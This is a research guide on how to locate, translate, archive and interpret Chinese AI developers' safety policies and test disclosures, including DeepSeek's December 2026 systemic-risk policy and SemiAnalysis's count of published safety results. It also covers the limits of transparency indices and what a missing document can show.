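1. Put the Chinese and the English side by side, one sentence to a row, with the link, the date and an archived copy at the top. If the original is unavailable, give each Chinese news report its own column and exclude machine-written ones.
2. Fix the glossary before translating, with compounds ahead of single words. It should also separate near-synonyms, such as the five words for testing, evaluation or assessment that *Chinese AISI Counterparts* used as search terms (评测, 评估, 测试, 检测 and 检验).
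3. Write "safety/security" wherever the context doesn't decide the matter. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* does this in the titles it cites, mainly to save time, and explains its choice in the main text where the ambiguity could mislead. A sentence on which a comparison depends needs that explanation too.
4. Give the Chinese to a second reader who hasn't seen the English. That person should mark who has to act, how strong the verb is and what exceptions there are, looking especially for 应, 须, 不得, 会, 可, 除非 ("unless") and 原则上 ("in principle"). Then compare these notes with the translation. In Yicai Global's paragraph on the committee, this check would find a "must" with no counterpart and a "may" that should be "will".

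If the two readers still disagree about a sentence, the comparison should quote the Chinese and give both readings.

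## Where developers publish, and how long documents stay up

Checking a translation requires the original Chinese text, which can be hard to get. DeepSeek put its systemic-risk policy on its website on 3 December 2026, and the news site Guancha reported the next day that the policy was no longer there. Other Chinese developers have published less, often in places that foreign readers seldom visit.

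### Six places to look

| Place | Do general search engines reach it? | Usual language | Who can change or remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company policy page | Usually, if other pages link to it | Chinese, with English for foreign users | The company, without notice |
| Model card or technical report on a code-sharing site | Yes | English on international sites, often Chinese on domestic ones | The developer or the site |
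| WeChat official account | Seldom | Chinese | The account holder or WeChat |
| Industry alliance | Its website, yes; its WeChat posts, seldom | Chinese, sometimes English | The alliance |
| Regulator's list or registry | Partly, because many entries are in attachments or databases | Chinese | The regulator |
| Stock-exchange prospectus | Yes | Chinese and English in Hong Kong, Chinese in Shanghai | The company, but only through further public filings |

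A company can replace a policy on its own website at any time without mentioning the old version. American developers revise their policies too, but numbered versions make changes easier to discuss. For example, in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades developers on safety, the reviewers urge Anthropic to reverse a change in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

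Code-sharing sites keep better records. GitHub and Hugging Face, the main international site for downloading models, normally keep a dated history of each saved edit to a model card. A developer can still delete the whole repository (the folder that holds the model and its card) or compress its history into one version.

A repository's creation date may be earlier than its public release, because developers can create a repository privately and open it later. The research firm SemiAnalysis used Hugging Face's records to establish that Z.ai created the repository for its GLM-5 model on 11 February 2026, but also cited press coverage for the date of the public release. Z.ai also distributes GLM-5 through ModelScope, an Alibaba site that serves users in mainland China, where the authorities block Hugging Face. A developer may update the model card on one site but not the other, so it is worth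 comparing the two.

A model can also be widely used before anyone can look up its card. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a model called Ox Alpha became popular on OpenRouter, which offers many companies' models, before Z.ai confirmed that it was GLM-5.3 Flash. Until then, its users didn't know which company's safety documents applied.

Industry alliances publish promises that a company may not repeat on its own website. Besides the December 2024 pledge, the AI Industry Alliance led commitments on AI agent safety that 13 Chinese companies signed, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. The think tank CAICT also publishes safety tests, but they are hard to use for comparing companies. ChinAI, a newsletter of translations by the political scientist Jeff Ding, notes that CAICT anonymises most of its results.

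CAICT's July 2025 test covered nine models from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes them as open-source coding models. CAICT rated one model's risk as "controllable", three as low and nine as medium; the other two were presumably high. Only four of the 15 models did better than medium, so at least five of Alibaba's nine must have been medium or worse. We can't draw a similar conclusion about Zhipu or DeepSeek, because all of Zhipu's models or both of DeepSeek's could have been among those four.

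Regulators' records are more complete but less detailed. In 2025, ChinAI reported on an analysis by Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium, who found 3,739 generative AI tools in China's algorithm registry. Schaefer noted that the United States has no comparable list. An entry can confirm that a company has registered a tool, but the public list doesn't include the safety assessment the company submitted to the regulator.

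Prospectuses are a newer source. Z.ai listed in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026 and later announced plans to list in Shanghai too, according to CAISI, the US government's centre for evaluating AI models. MiniMax listed in Hong Kong a day after Z.ai. A Hong Kong prospectus comes in Chinese and English, the company is legally liable for misleading statements in it, and the exchange keeps it online. However, its risk section is written for investors, so a company may describe at length how new rules could reduce its profits without explaining how it tests for dangerous abilities.

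### How readers reached DeepSeek's policy

DeepSeek published the policy as a Chinese PDF in the 透明度中心 ("transparency centre") of its website. The document is dated only December 2026, so the exact day comes from press reports. These reports vary in how much they help readers find the original.

| Beijing time | Account | Route to the document |
|---|---|---|
| 3 December, 21:43 | National Business Daily | Mentions DeepSeek's website, without a link |
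| 3 December, 21:47 | ITHome, in Sina's copy | Names the transparency centre; an image where the address should be |
| 3 December, 23:55 | Cheng | The full address, as text |
| 4 December, 07:54 | Liu | Names the transparency centre, without a link |
| 4 December | Yicai Global | Mentions DeepSeek's website, without a link |
| 4 December, 15:13 | TechNode | A link to the PDF |

Of these six accounts, only Cheng's and TechNode's link to the file. Sina's copy of ITHome's report has a picture where the address should be. A reader may be able to type the address from the picture, but a search engine that collects links won't find one there.

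The address contains few clues to what the document is. The file is in a folder named "transparency", and its name is 64 characters long, all digits or letters from *a* to *f*. A search engine can read the text inside a PDF once it finds a link, but nobody could guess this address. If the file were called "systemic-risk-policy-zh", a reader could at least try replacing "zh" with "en".

The string may help readers check saved copies of the document, though. It has the length and form of a SHA-256 hash, a kind of fingerprint that software computes from a file's contents. Many websites name files this way so that a changed file gets a new address. If DeepSeek did so, anyone with a saved copy can compute its hash and compare it with the address in Cheng's article. A match would show that the copy is identical to the file DeepSeek posted, but a mismatch wouldn't prove that the copy is different,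 because DeepSeek may have computed the string from something else or chosen it at random.

No English version had turned up by 5 December 2026. TechNode writes for English readers and would have had good reason to link to one, but its link leads to the Chinese PDF that Cheng cites. Yicai Global's English report doesn't mention one. DeepSeek could still have posted an English version at another unguessable address, or publish one later. Until one is found, researchers should attribute any English quotation from the policy to its translator, not to DeepSeek.

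Images in press articles preserve some of the document, but software often can't read them. Cheng writes that DeepSeek will take one or more listed measures if it finds a risk unacceptable, but the list is an image. Someone who pastes the article into a translation program would lose the list and might not notice.

DeepSeek's other important risk document of late 2026 is on Concordia AI's website rather than DeepSeek's. It is Concordia AI's assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an English PDF whose file name includes the model's name and the words "systemic risk assessment". Cheng gives the assessment a Chinese title and dates it to 25 November, while the English page dates from the afternoon of 26 November in Beijing, possibly because the Chinese version came first. Concordia AI modified the English page 25 minutes after publishing it, and the page's metadata doesn't show what changed.

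DeepSeek's policy should make such assessments easier to find in future. According to Cheng, it requires each model card to include any test results from outside evaluators.

Some evaluations never become public. DIGITIMES repeats a South China Morning Post report, based on unnamed sources, that DeepSeek had quietly completed an evaluation of frontier risks. The evaluation's scope and timing were not available.

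### What DeepSeek tells English readers

English readers can easily find another DeepSeek document, *Model Mechanism and Training Methods of DeepSeek*, which explains in English how the company trains its models, what data it uses and what can go wrong. The web address of DeepSeek's English privacy policy includes a language code, so readers can look for a Chinese counterpart by changing the code.

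The training document has a section on risks, but it covers none of the four areas in the December policy. DeepSeek divides risks into those that come from immature technology and those that come from misuse. Its main example of the first kind is "hallucination", in which a model states something false. Under misuse it lists privacy, copyright, data security, content safety, bias and discrimination. DeepSeek mentions internal risk management, safety assessments and red-teaming only as examples of its measures, and gives no thresholds or results.

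The two documents also differ on open release.

| Subject | English training document | Chinese policy, in press accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | DeepSeek publicly releases all of them | Release depends on the model's risk tier |
| Technical reports | A comprehensive report for each model | A model card for each general-purpose model, and a technical report where appropriate |
| Risks | Errors and misuse | Four systemic risks |

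An English reader who knew only the training document would think that DeepSeek releases every model's weights unconditionally. That may have been DeepSeek's practice when the company wrote the document, but the statement is not a promise about future models. The policy would be the better source for those.

The English policies that a search finds for DeepSeek discuss AI risk mainly in terms of errors, privacy and content. They give an incomplete picture, and a researcher who read only these would probably report that DeepSeek has no policy on severe risks.

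### What eight other developers have published

None of the other eight leading Chinese developers is known to have its own frontier safety framework. METR found none from a Chinese company in December 2025. The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 edition names five developers that had published and updated fuller frameworks, all of them American. Both sources predate late 2026, so they can't rule out a framework published since. The institute also covers few Chinese developers. Its November 2025 table on the Seoul commitments had columns for only three, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

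| Developer | Documents that bear on frontier risk | Where, and in which language |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Framework for open-weight models, written with Concordia AI; hacking-test scores for GLM-5.3; Seoul commitments; December 2024 pledge | Framework in English; commitments in English; pledge in Chinese and English |
| MiniMax | Seoul commitments; December 2024 pledge | Commitments in English; pledge in Chinese and English |
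| Alibaba | December 2024 pledge | Chinese and English |
| Baidu | December 2024 pledge | Chinese and English |
| Moonshot | No framework known; Concordia AI tested its Kimi K3 for comparison with DeepSeek's model | Test results in English, on Concordia AI's site |
| Tencent | No framework known | – |
| ByteDance | No framework known | – |
| StepFun | No framework known | – |

Z.ai has published the most. Its framework with Concordia AI offers a method for any developer of open-weight models, but isn't a policy that commits Z.ai. The staged release of GLM-5.3 is better evidence of what the company does. Z.ai published the model's scores on CyberGym and ExploitBench, two tests of hacking skill, and held back the weights for two weeks of evaluation.

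Developers usually publish such information with a model, and it stays with that model. A reader who looks for a page called "safety policy" on Z.ai's website could miss the test scores. The scores also don't show what Z.ai will do with its next model. When CAISI assessed the earlier GLM-5.2, it used Z.ai's self-reported evaluations alongside its own tests.

Z.ai and MiniMax both promised in the Seoul commitments to publish a framework, so if either company's framework is missing, it is worth asking the company about it. The December 2024 pledge that Alibaba and Baidu signed contains no such promise.

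The table's entries for the last four developers describe only what surveys and reports have found, so other documents may exist. A model card or technical report from any of these developers may contain safety tests. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu are also listed in Hong Kong, where companies must publish annual reports on environmental, social and governance matters. These reports come in Chinese and English and are a reasonable place to look for mentions of internal AI committees, though they are less likely to contain thresholds.

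Concordia AI's publications are the best English starting point for all eight. In July 2026, its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, announced that year's edition of Concordia AI's annual report on the subject, along with an interactive website. The newsletter can run late. It covered the December 2024 pledge in an issue on January to March 2025, which Concordia AI had delayed because of the French summit and other work.

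### How WeChat articles disappear

Many announcements reach the Chinese public first through WeChat official accounts. CAICT used one in April 2024 to publish the first results of its AI safety benchmark. Two weeks earlier, Concordia AI had used its own account to invite companies and others to submit examples of good practice in frontier AI safety. Posts on WeChat can reach a very large audience, and users forwarded one warning about OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents, more than 100,000 times.

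Each WeChat article has a web address that normally opens in any browser without an account. But general search engines seldom list these articles, because Tencent, which owns WeChat, restricts search engines' crawlers. Readers therefore usually have to search inside the app. In October 2021, some articles briefly appeared in Google and Bing, which Tencent attributed to a technical fault.

Either the account holder or WeChat can remove an article. The address then shows a short notice instead, and its wording indicates who acted.

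| Usual notice | Meaning | Who removed the article |
|---|---|---|
| 该内容已被发布者删除 | The publisher has deleted this content | The account holder |
| 此内容因违规无法查看 | This content can't be viewed because it broke the rules | WeChat |
| 此内容被投诉且经审核涉嫌侵权，无法查看 | After a complaint and a review, this content can't be viewed because it may infringe someone's rights | WeChat, at someone else's request |
| 此账号已被屏蔽，内容无法查看 | This account has been blocked, so its content can't be viewed | WeChat, for the whole account |

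The notice doesn't explain why. An account holder may delete an article because it contains a mistake, because its advice is out of date, or because an official phoned to ask for its removal. "Broke the rules" can refer to WeChat's own terms or to government regulations, and an account's safety articles may be gone because the account was blocked over a post on another subject. A screenshot of the notice is therefore evidence that an article was removed and of who removed it, but not that the developer changed its safety policy.

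WeChat allows only small corrections to a published article, so publishers usually make longer revisions by deleting the article and posting a new one at a new address. Even a small correction can change the meaning of a policy text, because one character can turn a requirement into a recommendation.

Ordinary web archives miss WeChat articles for several reasons. The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine finds many of its pages by following links, and few pages on the open web link to WeChat articles. Links copied from search results may contain a temporary code and stop working within hours. WeChat shows suspected bots a verification page, which the archive may save instead of the article. Even a successful capture can lack images, because WeChat loads them only as the reader scrolls down. If an organisation posted its document as a series of page images, the capture may not include the document's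 text.

Some accounts leave a document out of the article and send it to readers who message them a keyword. No crawler will send the keyword, so someone has to request the file and save it by hand.

### Documents withdrawn, changed or left to age

DeepSeek's policy is the only known example of a safety document that one of these developers may have posted briefly and then withdrawn. Only Guancha reported the removal, and nobody has confirmed a permanent withdrawal. TechNode linked to the PDF on the afternoon of 4 December, but the link doesn't prove that the file still opened.

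DeepSeek may have withdrawn the policy, taken it down for revision or moved it, or the page may have failed for a few hours. DeepSeek may also have removed the entry in the transparency centre but left the PDF on its server, since deleting a link does not delete the file. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would have to try the transparency centre and the PDF's address separately, on several days, and record both results.

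Another recorded change at DeepSeek is even harder to interpret. ConductAtlas (2026), a commercial service that monitors companies' legal and policy documents, logged an update to the DeepSeek Model License on 13 May 2026. Its software counted three sentences removed and two modified, leaving three in the document. ConductAtlas marked the importance of the change as unknown and its analysis as pending. Some of DeepSeek's model licences have restricted harmful uses, so a shorter licence could mean weaker restrictions. It could equally mean that the software had captured a different licence or a page with less text around it. Without both versions to compare, the entry is not evidence that DeepSeek withdrew a safety rule.

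There is better evidence that Chinese organisations stop updating safety material and leave it online. In 2025 ChinAI checked three Chinese safety benchmarks. SuperCLUE, a benchmarking group, had published a safety test in September 2023 and last updated the test's GitHub page in January 2024, although it was posting news about its other benchmarks every week. The page for Flames, a test of model values by Shanghai AI Lab and Fudan University, had not changed since 11 December 2023.

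CAICT kept updating its benchmark every quarter, but the published results became narrower. The first round, in April 2024, included "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity". The May 2025 update covered only hallucination.

Ding thought "abandoned" was probably too harsh, because he might have missed something and companies could still run the tests themselves. A reader who finds one of these pages in 2026 may still mistake a ranking of 2023 models for a current one, so the date of the last update needs recording as well as the date of publication.

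### A monitor that saved the wrong page

Automated monitoring could help catch unannounced changes to documents. ConductAtlas visits companies' policy pages on a schedule, stores what it receives, and compares each version with the last. For DeepSeek, it tracked five documents and had captured 64 versions by November 2026.

The program had never captured three of the five documents. When it requested DeepSeek's privacy policy, the website returned a CAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from programs. The program could not pass, so it stored the CAPTCHA page instead. It has the same problem with DeepSeek's terms of use and acceptable use policy. Of the 64 versions, 59 are captures of the model licence.

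ConductAtlas's snapshot of the privacy policy is a copy of the CAPTCHA page. Its record still gives the time of capture (5 May 2026, 06:15 UTC), an identification number and a SHA-256 hash, with ticks for "Snapshot stored", "Text extracted", "Change verified" and "Hash verified". The hash may well be correct for the CAPTCHA page.

ConductAtlas rightly says in the summary above these ticks that the page is not a privacy policy, and it gives DeepSeek no overall score because it has too little information. The problem is in the table of individual topics, where ConductAtlas marks data sharing, data retention and the use of people's data for AI training as "not stated".

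DeepSeek does state its position on at least one of these. In its English training document, it says that user input may make up a small part of the training data and that users can opt out. People who visit the site themselves can also read DeepSeek's privacy policy. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, part of a project that rates developers' openness, quotes the policy's passages on location, cookies and payments. "Not stated" in ConductAtlas's table therefore means that its program hadn't read the answer. Anyone who copied the table into a comparison would wrongly record three omissions by DeepSeek.

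ConductAtlas's counts also need checking. Its overview lists one change in total for DeepSeek, on 18 September 2026, although its log also contains the licence change of 13 May. ConductAtlas may have reclassified the earlier change, but the overview includes no explanation of the difference.

The software could have caught the CAPTCHA pages by checking each capture, before storing it, for a phrase the document must include, such as "personal data" for a privacy policy or 系统性风险 ("systemic risk") for DeepSeek's December policy. It could also reject a page much shorter than expected. Someone should still open the first capture of each document, because the phrase can appear in a menu or an error message.

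### Recording a source

*Chinese AISI Counterparts* is a good model for citing documents that may disappear. For a WeChat article, it gives the account's name, the Chinese title, an English translation, the date, the original address and the address of an archived copy at Perma, which saves web pages on request. If both the article and the copy disappear, readers can still search for a reprint by its Chinese title, which they couldn't do with only an English one.

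The record on DeepSeek's policy should contain more, given how important the document is. The entries below use only what press accounts had established by 5 December 2026.

| What to record | Entry for DeepSeek's policy | Why it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese title | 《DeepSeek AI系统性风险管理政策摘要》 | Finds reprints and press accounts |
| Language and length | Chinese, 12 pages | Exposes missing pages or a different edition |
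| Date on the document | December 2026, no day | Separates the issuer's date from the reader's |
| First known report | 3 December, 21:43 Beijing time | Gives the latest time at which it can have appeared |
| Place | Transparency centre, with the PDF at a separate address | Allows separate checks of the page and the file |
| Date and time seen | To be filled in by each reader, with the time zone | Shows when the document was still available |
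| File hash | To be computed from the saved PDF | Shows whether two copies are identical |
| Archived copy | Address and date of the copy | Lets others check a quotation |
| Screenshot | The transparency centre page, including its menu | Preserves the context that a PDF lacks |

The time zone matters more than usual because the policy may have been online for only about a day, and two readers who saw it at the same moment could record different dates. Liu's report appeared on the morning of 4 December in Beijing, when it was still the evening of 3 December in New York.

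Even a tiny change to a file produces a completely different hash, so if two people saved DeepSeek's PDF independently and their hashes match, their copies are identical. A hash doesn't show where a file came from or when, so it should accompany an archived copy made by a third party. Hashes work better for PDFs than for web pages, because many pages contain hidden codes that change with every visit and give two captures of the same policy different hashes. For a web page, it is better to extract the text and compare that.

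Screenshots are easy to fake, so they are weak evidence on their own. But they can preserve things other methods miss, such as a deletion notice, a CAPTCHA or the heading a company put its policy under. A full-page screenshot also keeps the images in a WeChat article, if the person taking it scrolls to the end first.

When first reading a document, the researcher should save the original file, submit its address to at least one archive, and open the archived copy to check that it contains the document. The researcher should do the same for news reports about the policy. Cheng's article, for example, was uploaded to a platform by the publication that wrote it, and either the publication or the platform could remove it.

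Notices like the one under Liu's article forbid republishing the text, which is different from keeping a copy for checking. A researcher can keep a private copy, cite the public archive, and quote only the sentences the comparison depends on.

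## What a missing document shows

A researcher who looks for a Chinese developer's frontier safety framework will usually not find one, and has to decide what to write in the comparison table. "None" could be wrong, because a framework can be missing from the table for five reasons, and only one of them is that the developer has no policy.

### Five explanations for an empty cell

| Explanation | Good evidence for it | Weak evidence for it |
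|---|---|---|
| The developer has no policy | Its own statement, for instance in a reply to a questionnaire | A failed search |
| It has a policy but keeps it internal | A public summary, or a description of the committee that applies the policy | A general assurance that it takes safety seriously |
| It published the policy and removed it | An archived copy, or several dated reports that quote the text | A dead link |
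| The policy is public but the researcher missed it | A copy that turns up later with a date before the search | The developer's size or reputation |
| The researcher found it but misread it | A second reader of the Chinese who reaches a different answer | An odd-sounding translation |

Outsiders can almost never prove that a developer has no policy. The best evidence would be a written reply from the company confirming this, but a company without a policy has little reason to send one. A reply saying that the company is still working on a policy would be nearly as good.

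According to Beijing News, DeepSeek's 12-page document summarises a longer internal framework, so at least one Chinese developer has safety rules that outsiders can't read. DeepSeek also illustrates three of the other explanations. Guancha reported that the summary had disappeared from the website within a day. A search of titles for "AI safety" would miss it, and several press accounts misstate its central rule. It is therefore better to record a status for each document than for each company.

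Researchers can test whether a search is likely to miss documents by trying it on ones they know exist. If a method that finds nothing for StepFun also fails to find DeepSeek's policy, the StepFun result is very weak evidence that no document exists. DeepSeek's safety report on its R1 model is a harder test, because it came out in the supplementary material to a *Nature* article eight months after the model's release in January 2025. Someone who checked only the model card and the company's website would have missed it.

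A researcher who misreads a document can also fill in a cell that should be empty. For example, someone who mistakes a filing assessment for a test of dangerous abilities will credit the developer with an evaluation it may never have run.

### SemiAnalysis's count of 857 releases

SemiAnalysis's *Beijing Will Not Pace the Frontier* (October 2026) is the most ambitious attempt to measure how much Chinese developers publish, though it covers test results for particular models, not policies. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which draws on a Reuters report, SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 releases from 2021 to 15 September 2026 by Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. It found a published safety result that it could match to a specific model for 31 of them.

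SecurityLab (2026), a Russian news site on computer security, adds some details about timing. Together, the two accounts allow a fuller breakdown.

| What SemiAnalysis found | Releases | Share of 857 |
|---|---|---|
| A matched result at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| A matched result after launch | 16 | 1.9% |
| A matched result, timing not reported | 6 | 0.7% |
| Some disclosure, but no matched result | 13 | 1.5% |
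| No disclosure | 813 | 94.9% |

The six and the 13 come from subtraction. Neither account describes the 13 releases. They might include models whose developer mentioned safety testing without giving results, or gave a result for a whole family of models. Adding the 13 to the 31 gives 44 releases with some disclosure, or 5.1%.

For the 16 late results, the median delay was 42 days and the longest was 349. Late publication also happens outside China. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later.

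SemiAnalysis counted results on harmful answers, attempts to bypass restrictions, privacy, refusals and dangerous capabilities. This definition of safety is broad enough that a content safety score alone would meet it. Of the nine documents available at launch, four covered behavioural safety. Only three documents, apparently among the same nine, included tests of cyberattack or biological capabilities. SecurityLab reports that GLM-5.3 came closest to such an assessment. Those three documents, about 0.35% of the releases, are more relevant than the 31 for a comparison with US frontier safety frameworks.

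SecurityLab calls reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, the most noticeable gap because 93% of them had no published results. But SemiAnalysis found no disclosure for 94.9% of all releases, so developers weren't unusually silent about reasoning models. The gap may still matter more for these models because they tend to be more capable.

The 3.6% also depends on what is counted. A small variant counts as much as a flagship model, so a developer that publishes one thorough report and then releases ten smaller versions will have a low percentage. The period also begins in 2021, two years before METR introduced the idea of a frontier safety framework. Neither account gives a figure for American developers. They probably publish results for a larger share of their models, but counting all their minor releases would lower their share too, so the 3.6% can't show how large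 the difference between the two countries is.

### Which languages and channels the count covered

Neither China Economic Review nor SecurityLab reports which languages SemiAnalysis searched in or which sites it checked. SemiAnalysis used Hugging Face and press coverage to date GLM-5, but that doesn't show whether it looked for test results in WeChat articles, on ModelScope or in Chinese technical reports.

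This matters most for developers whose customers are mainly in China. A search that relied on English model cards would cover DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen models fairly well, because foreign developers download those models in large numbers. It would be much less reliable for a model that Baidu offers only to Chinese customers.

Who wrote a document matters as well as where it is. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, describes the count as covering safety reports from the developers themselves. If that is right, the count would leave out tests by other organisations, including CAICT's. Most results from CAICT's 15-model test, which ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* revisits, are anonymous, so nobody could match them to models anyway. If CAICT named all 15 models and none was already among the 31, the total would rise to 46 releases, or 5.4%.

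### If the search missed half the results

Without a description of the search, a reader can still ask how bad it would have to be to change the conclusion. If *r* is the share of existing matched results that SemiAnalysis found, the true share of releases with a result is

$$\frac{31}{857\,r}$$

| Share of existing results found | Results that exist | Share of releases |
|---|---|---|
| All | 31 | 3.6% |
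| Half | 62 | 7.2% |
| A quarter | 124 | 14.5% |
| A tenth | 310 | 36.2% |

If SemiAnalysis missed half of all matched results, the share of releases with a published result doubles to about 7.2%. If it missed launch results at the same rate, their share rises from 1.1% to 2.1%, and the number of documents with cyber or biological tests rises from three to six. For half of all releases to have a published result, SemiAnalysis would have had to miss about 93% of the results, which is hard to believe even for a search that ignored WeChat. The finding that these developers seldom published model-specific results therefore holds even if the search was rather poor.

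Findings about a single developer are much less secure. Missed documents are unlikely to be spread evenly across developers, because a company that publishes one result in an obscure place will probably publish the next one there too. Thirty-one missing results would hardly change the overall findings, but if most of them came from Baidu or StepFun, that company would go from apparently silent to one of the most open of the nine. Neither press account gives figures by developer, so neither can support the claim that a particular company published nothing.

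Doubling the number of published results also gives no information about unpublished tests, which both accounts note companies may have run. The number of releases tested could be anywhere from a few dozen to nearly all 857, and a better search of public sources wouldn't narrow that range much.

A second search could replace the guess about *r* with an estimate. Suppose another team, working independently, found 30 matched results, 20 of which were also on SemiAnalysis's list (the figures are invented). SemiAnalysis would then have found two thirds of the second team's results. If it found two thirds of all results, about 46 exist, and the share of releases is 5.4%. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. The method fails if both teams skip the same places, such as WeChat, because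 their lists will overlap heavily even though both miss everything there.

Even if SemiAnalysis made no errors, the figure for late results will probably rise as more results are published. Those results can't raise the launch figure. The median delay was six weeks, but a model released on 15 September had been out for less than four weeks when Reuters covered the count on 9 October. Concordia AI's assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 appeared in late November, about three and a half months after the model's release if the number in its name is the release date.

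### What headlines made of the count

Thorbecke writes that only 3.6% of the releases "were accompanied by a published safety report". That figure includes results published up to 349 days after launch, and only 1.1% of releases had a published result by launch. "Safety report" also sounds more substantial than a published result, which might be a single score in a technical paper.

SecurityLab goes much further in its headline, claiming that China has thrown out safety rules to beat Silicon Valley. The article reports no such decision. A reader who sees only the headline in search results would mistake a count of missing documents for a change in Chinese policy.

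Thorbecke argues that Chinese companies have become more serious about safety since the count. Her best example is Tencent, which published an 81-page system card (a long report on a model's abilities and risks) for its Hy4 model. The card includes evaluations of frontier risks by independent third parties, which she describes as a first for a major Chinese AI company. Tencent still has no known frontier safety framework, so its cell in a table of companies' policies would be empty despite its published evaluations.

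Some of her other examples are actions companies took rather than documents they published. Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Alibaba introduced new guardrails and kept the more powerful version of its flagship closed. A developer could do all of this without publishing any test results, and SemiAnalysis would not have counted any of it.

### How two indices treat silence

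Two well-known rankings have to turn missing documents into grades, and they do it differently.

The Future of Life Institute gathers public evidence about each developer and sends the companies a questionnaire. Outside experts then read the material and grade each company from A to F in several areas. No formula scores a missing document as zero, so each expert has to decide how much its absence should count. A company that doesn't answer the questionnaire loses a chance to tell the experts about unpublished work.

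The institute's July 2025 edition gave DeepSeek and Zhipu an F overall. The institute cautioned that the index rewards self-governance and information sharing, which are much less prominent norms among Chinese companies, and that these companies rely less on their own rules because China already regulates advanced AI. The caution is fair, but it doesn't mean the missing safeguards exist elsewhere, since the filing standard requires no tests for the severe risks that US frameworks cover.

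In the December 2025 edition, the experts gave DeepSeek and Z.ai a D and Alibaba Cloud a D−. METR still knew of no Chinese frontier safety framework that month, so the experts evidently didn't automatically fail companies for lacking one.

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index treats missing information more strictly. It has 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a developer discloses where its training data came from, and a company gets a point only for what it has disclosed. If a company doesn't prepare a report on its own practices, the Stanford team compiles one from public sources, and anything the team can't find scores zero. In the December 2025 edition, DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26, against an average of about 41 for the 13 companies.

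A transparency index is right to give a developer zero for something it doesn't disclose, because the index measures disclosure. But readers may mistake the total for a safety rating. DeepSeek scored one point more than Meta in Stanford's index, while the Future of Life Institute's experts ranked it slightly below Meta on safety the same month. These results are compatible because Stanford gives points for openness about many things, including how a company built its model, and a developer can be very open about that while publishing nothing on biological weapons.

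A search that misses a document affects both indices. The error is easier to find in Stanford's index, because each zero belongs to a specific question and a reader who knows of a relevant Chinese document can challenge it. An expert's letter grade combines many judgements, so it is harder to tell which missing document lowered it.

### The reports of DeepSeek's private tests

The best-known claim about unpublished testing by a Chinese developer is also about DeepSeek. In September 2025, the South China Morning Post reported that the company had privately conducted a frontier-risk evaluation. At the time, an outsider would have found no DeepSeek policy on such risks.

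The claim is plausible but weakly supported. The newspaper's sources were unnamed, and DIGITIMES added no evidence of its own, so the two articles count as one source. Without published results or methods, nobody could judge whether the tests were serious. An evaluation of frontier risks could mean anything from months of work with biology specialists to an afternoon with a public set of questions. Someone close to DeepSeek could also have wanted the company to look responsible when Chinese officials were paying more attention to the subject.

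DeepSeek's later behaviour makes the claim somewhat more likely. By December 2026 the company had paid for an outside assessment of severe risks and published rules for its own assessments. It may well have started with private tests a year earlier, but it may also have started in 2026. Confirming the claim would require something like a dated internal report or a later DeepSeek paper that describes the 2025 tests.

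Official concern about catastrophic risk is even weaker evidence. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk* notes that China's 2025 National Emergency Response Plan puts AI security incidents in the same category as earthquakes and epidemics, and infers that officials think AI could soon cause mass casualties. The plan only weakly supports that inference, because governments also plan for events they consider unlikely. In any case, a state plan can't show that a company tested a particular model.

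In a comparison, the entry for September 2025 should read "private evaluation reported, unconfirmed". If it read "no evaluation", readers would not learn about the report, and if it read "evaluated for frontier risks", they would think the report had been confirmed.

### Whether unpublished work should earn credit

Many people who grade developers would give DeepSeek no credit for those tests, for good reasons. Outsiders can't check whether a private evaluation was done well, or done at all. If graders accepted private claims, any developer could get credit for tests it hadn't run. Companies that publish would be at a disadvantage, because they would expose their methods to criticism while competitors that don't publish got the same credit. Publishing also lets other developers reuse a test and helps governments prepare for the risks it reveals.

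Disclosure is different from practice. A developer that tests carefully and publishes nothing should score zero for disclosure, but a zero for practice would be wrong. Its practice should be recorded as "unknown", because a missing document doesn't show whether testing took place. A published policy doesn't prove good practice either, since the company may not follow it.

How much silence reveals about practice depends on how likely a developer would be to publish if it had run tests. Let *p* be the probability, before any search, that the developer tested its model. Let *d* be the probability that a developer that had tested would publish the results, and *r* the probability that the search would find them. If developers that haven't tested publish nothing, the probability that the developer tested after a search finds nothing is

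$$P(\text{tested}\mid\text{nothing found})=\frac{p\,(1-dr)}{1-p\,dr}$$

Suppose that *p* is 50% and the search finds 80% of published results. If nine in ten developers that test also publish, a failed search lowers the probability that a developer tested from 50% to 22%. If only one in ten publishes, that probability falls only to 48%. The figures are invented, but American companies that have promised to publish are closer to the first case, and Chinese companies were probably closer to the second for most of the period SemiAnalysis covered. An empty cell is therefore much stronger evidence that one of these American companies did not test than that a Chinese company did not.

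This doesn't mean anyone has to trust the Chinese developer. A government deciding whether to allow a model in its hospitals can reasonably demand published evidence and refuse the model if there is none. It doesn't have to claim that the developer never ran a test.

A missing document can also become more informative after a company promises to publish it. DeepSeek's December 2026 policy requires each model card to summarise the results of the company's risk assessment. If the policy is still in force at DeepSeek's next major release and the card has no such summary, the omission will be much more informative than it would have been a year earlier, because it will mean that DeepSeek either didn't assess the model or assessed it and broke its own disclosure rule. Before drawing that conclusion, a researcher would have to check that they hadn't missed the card or read an outdated one, for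 instance by comparing the versions on Hugging Face and ModelScope.
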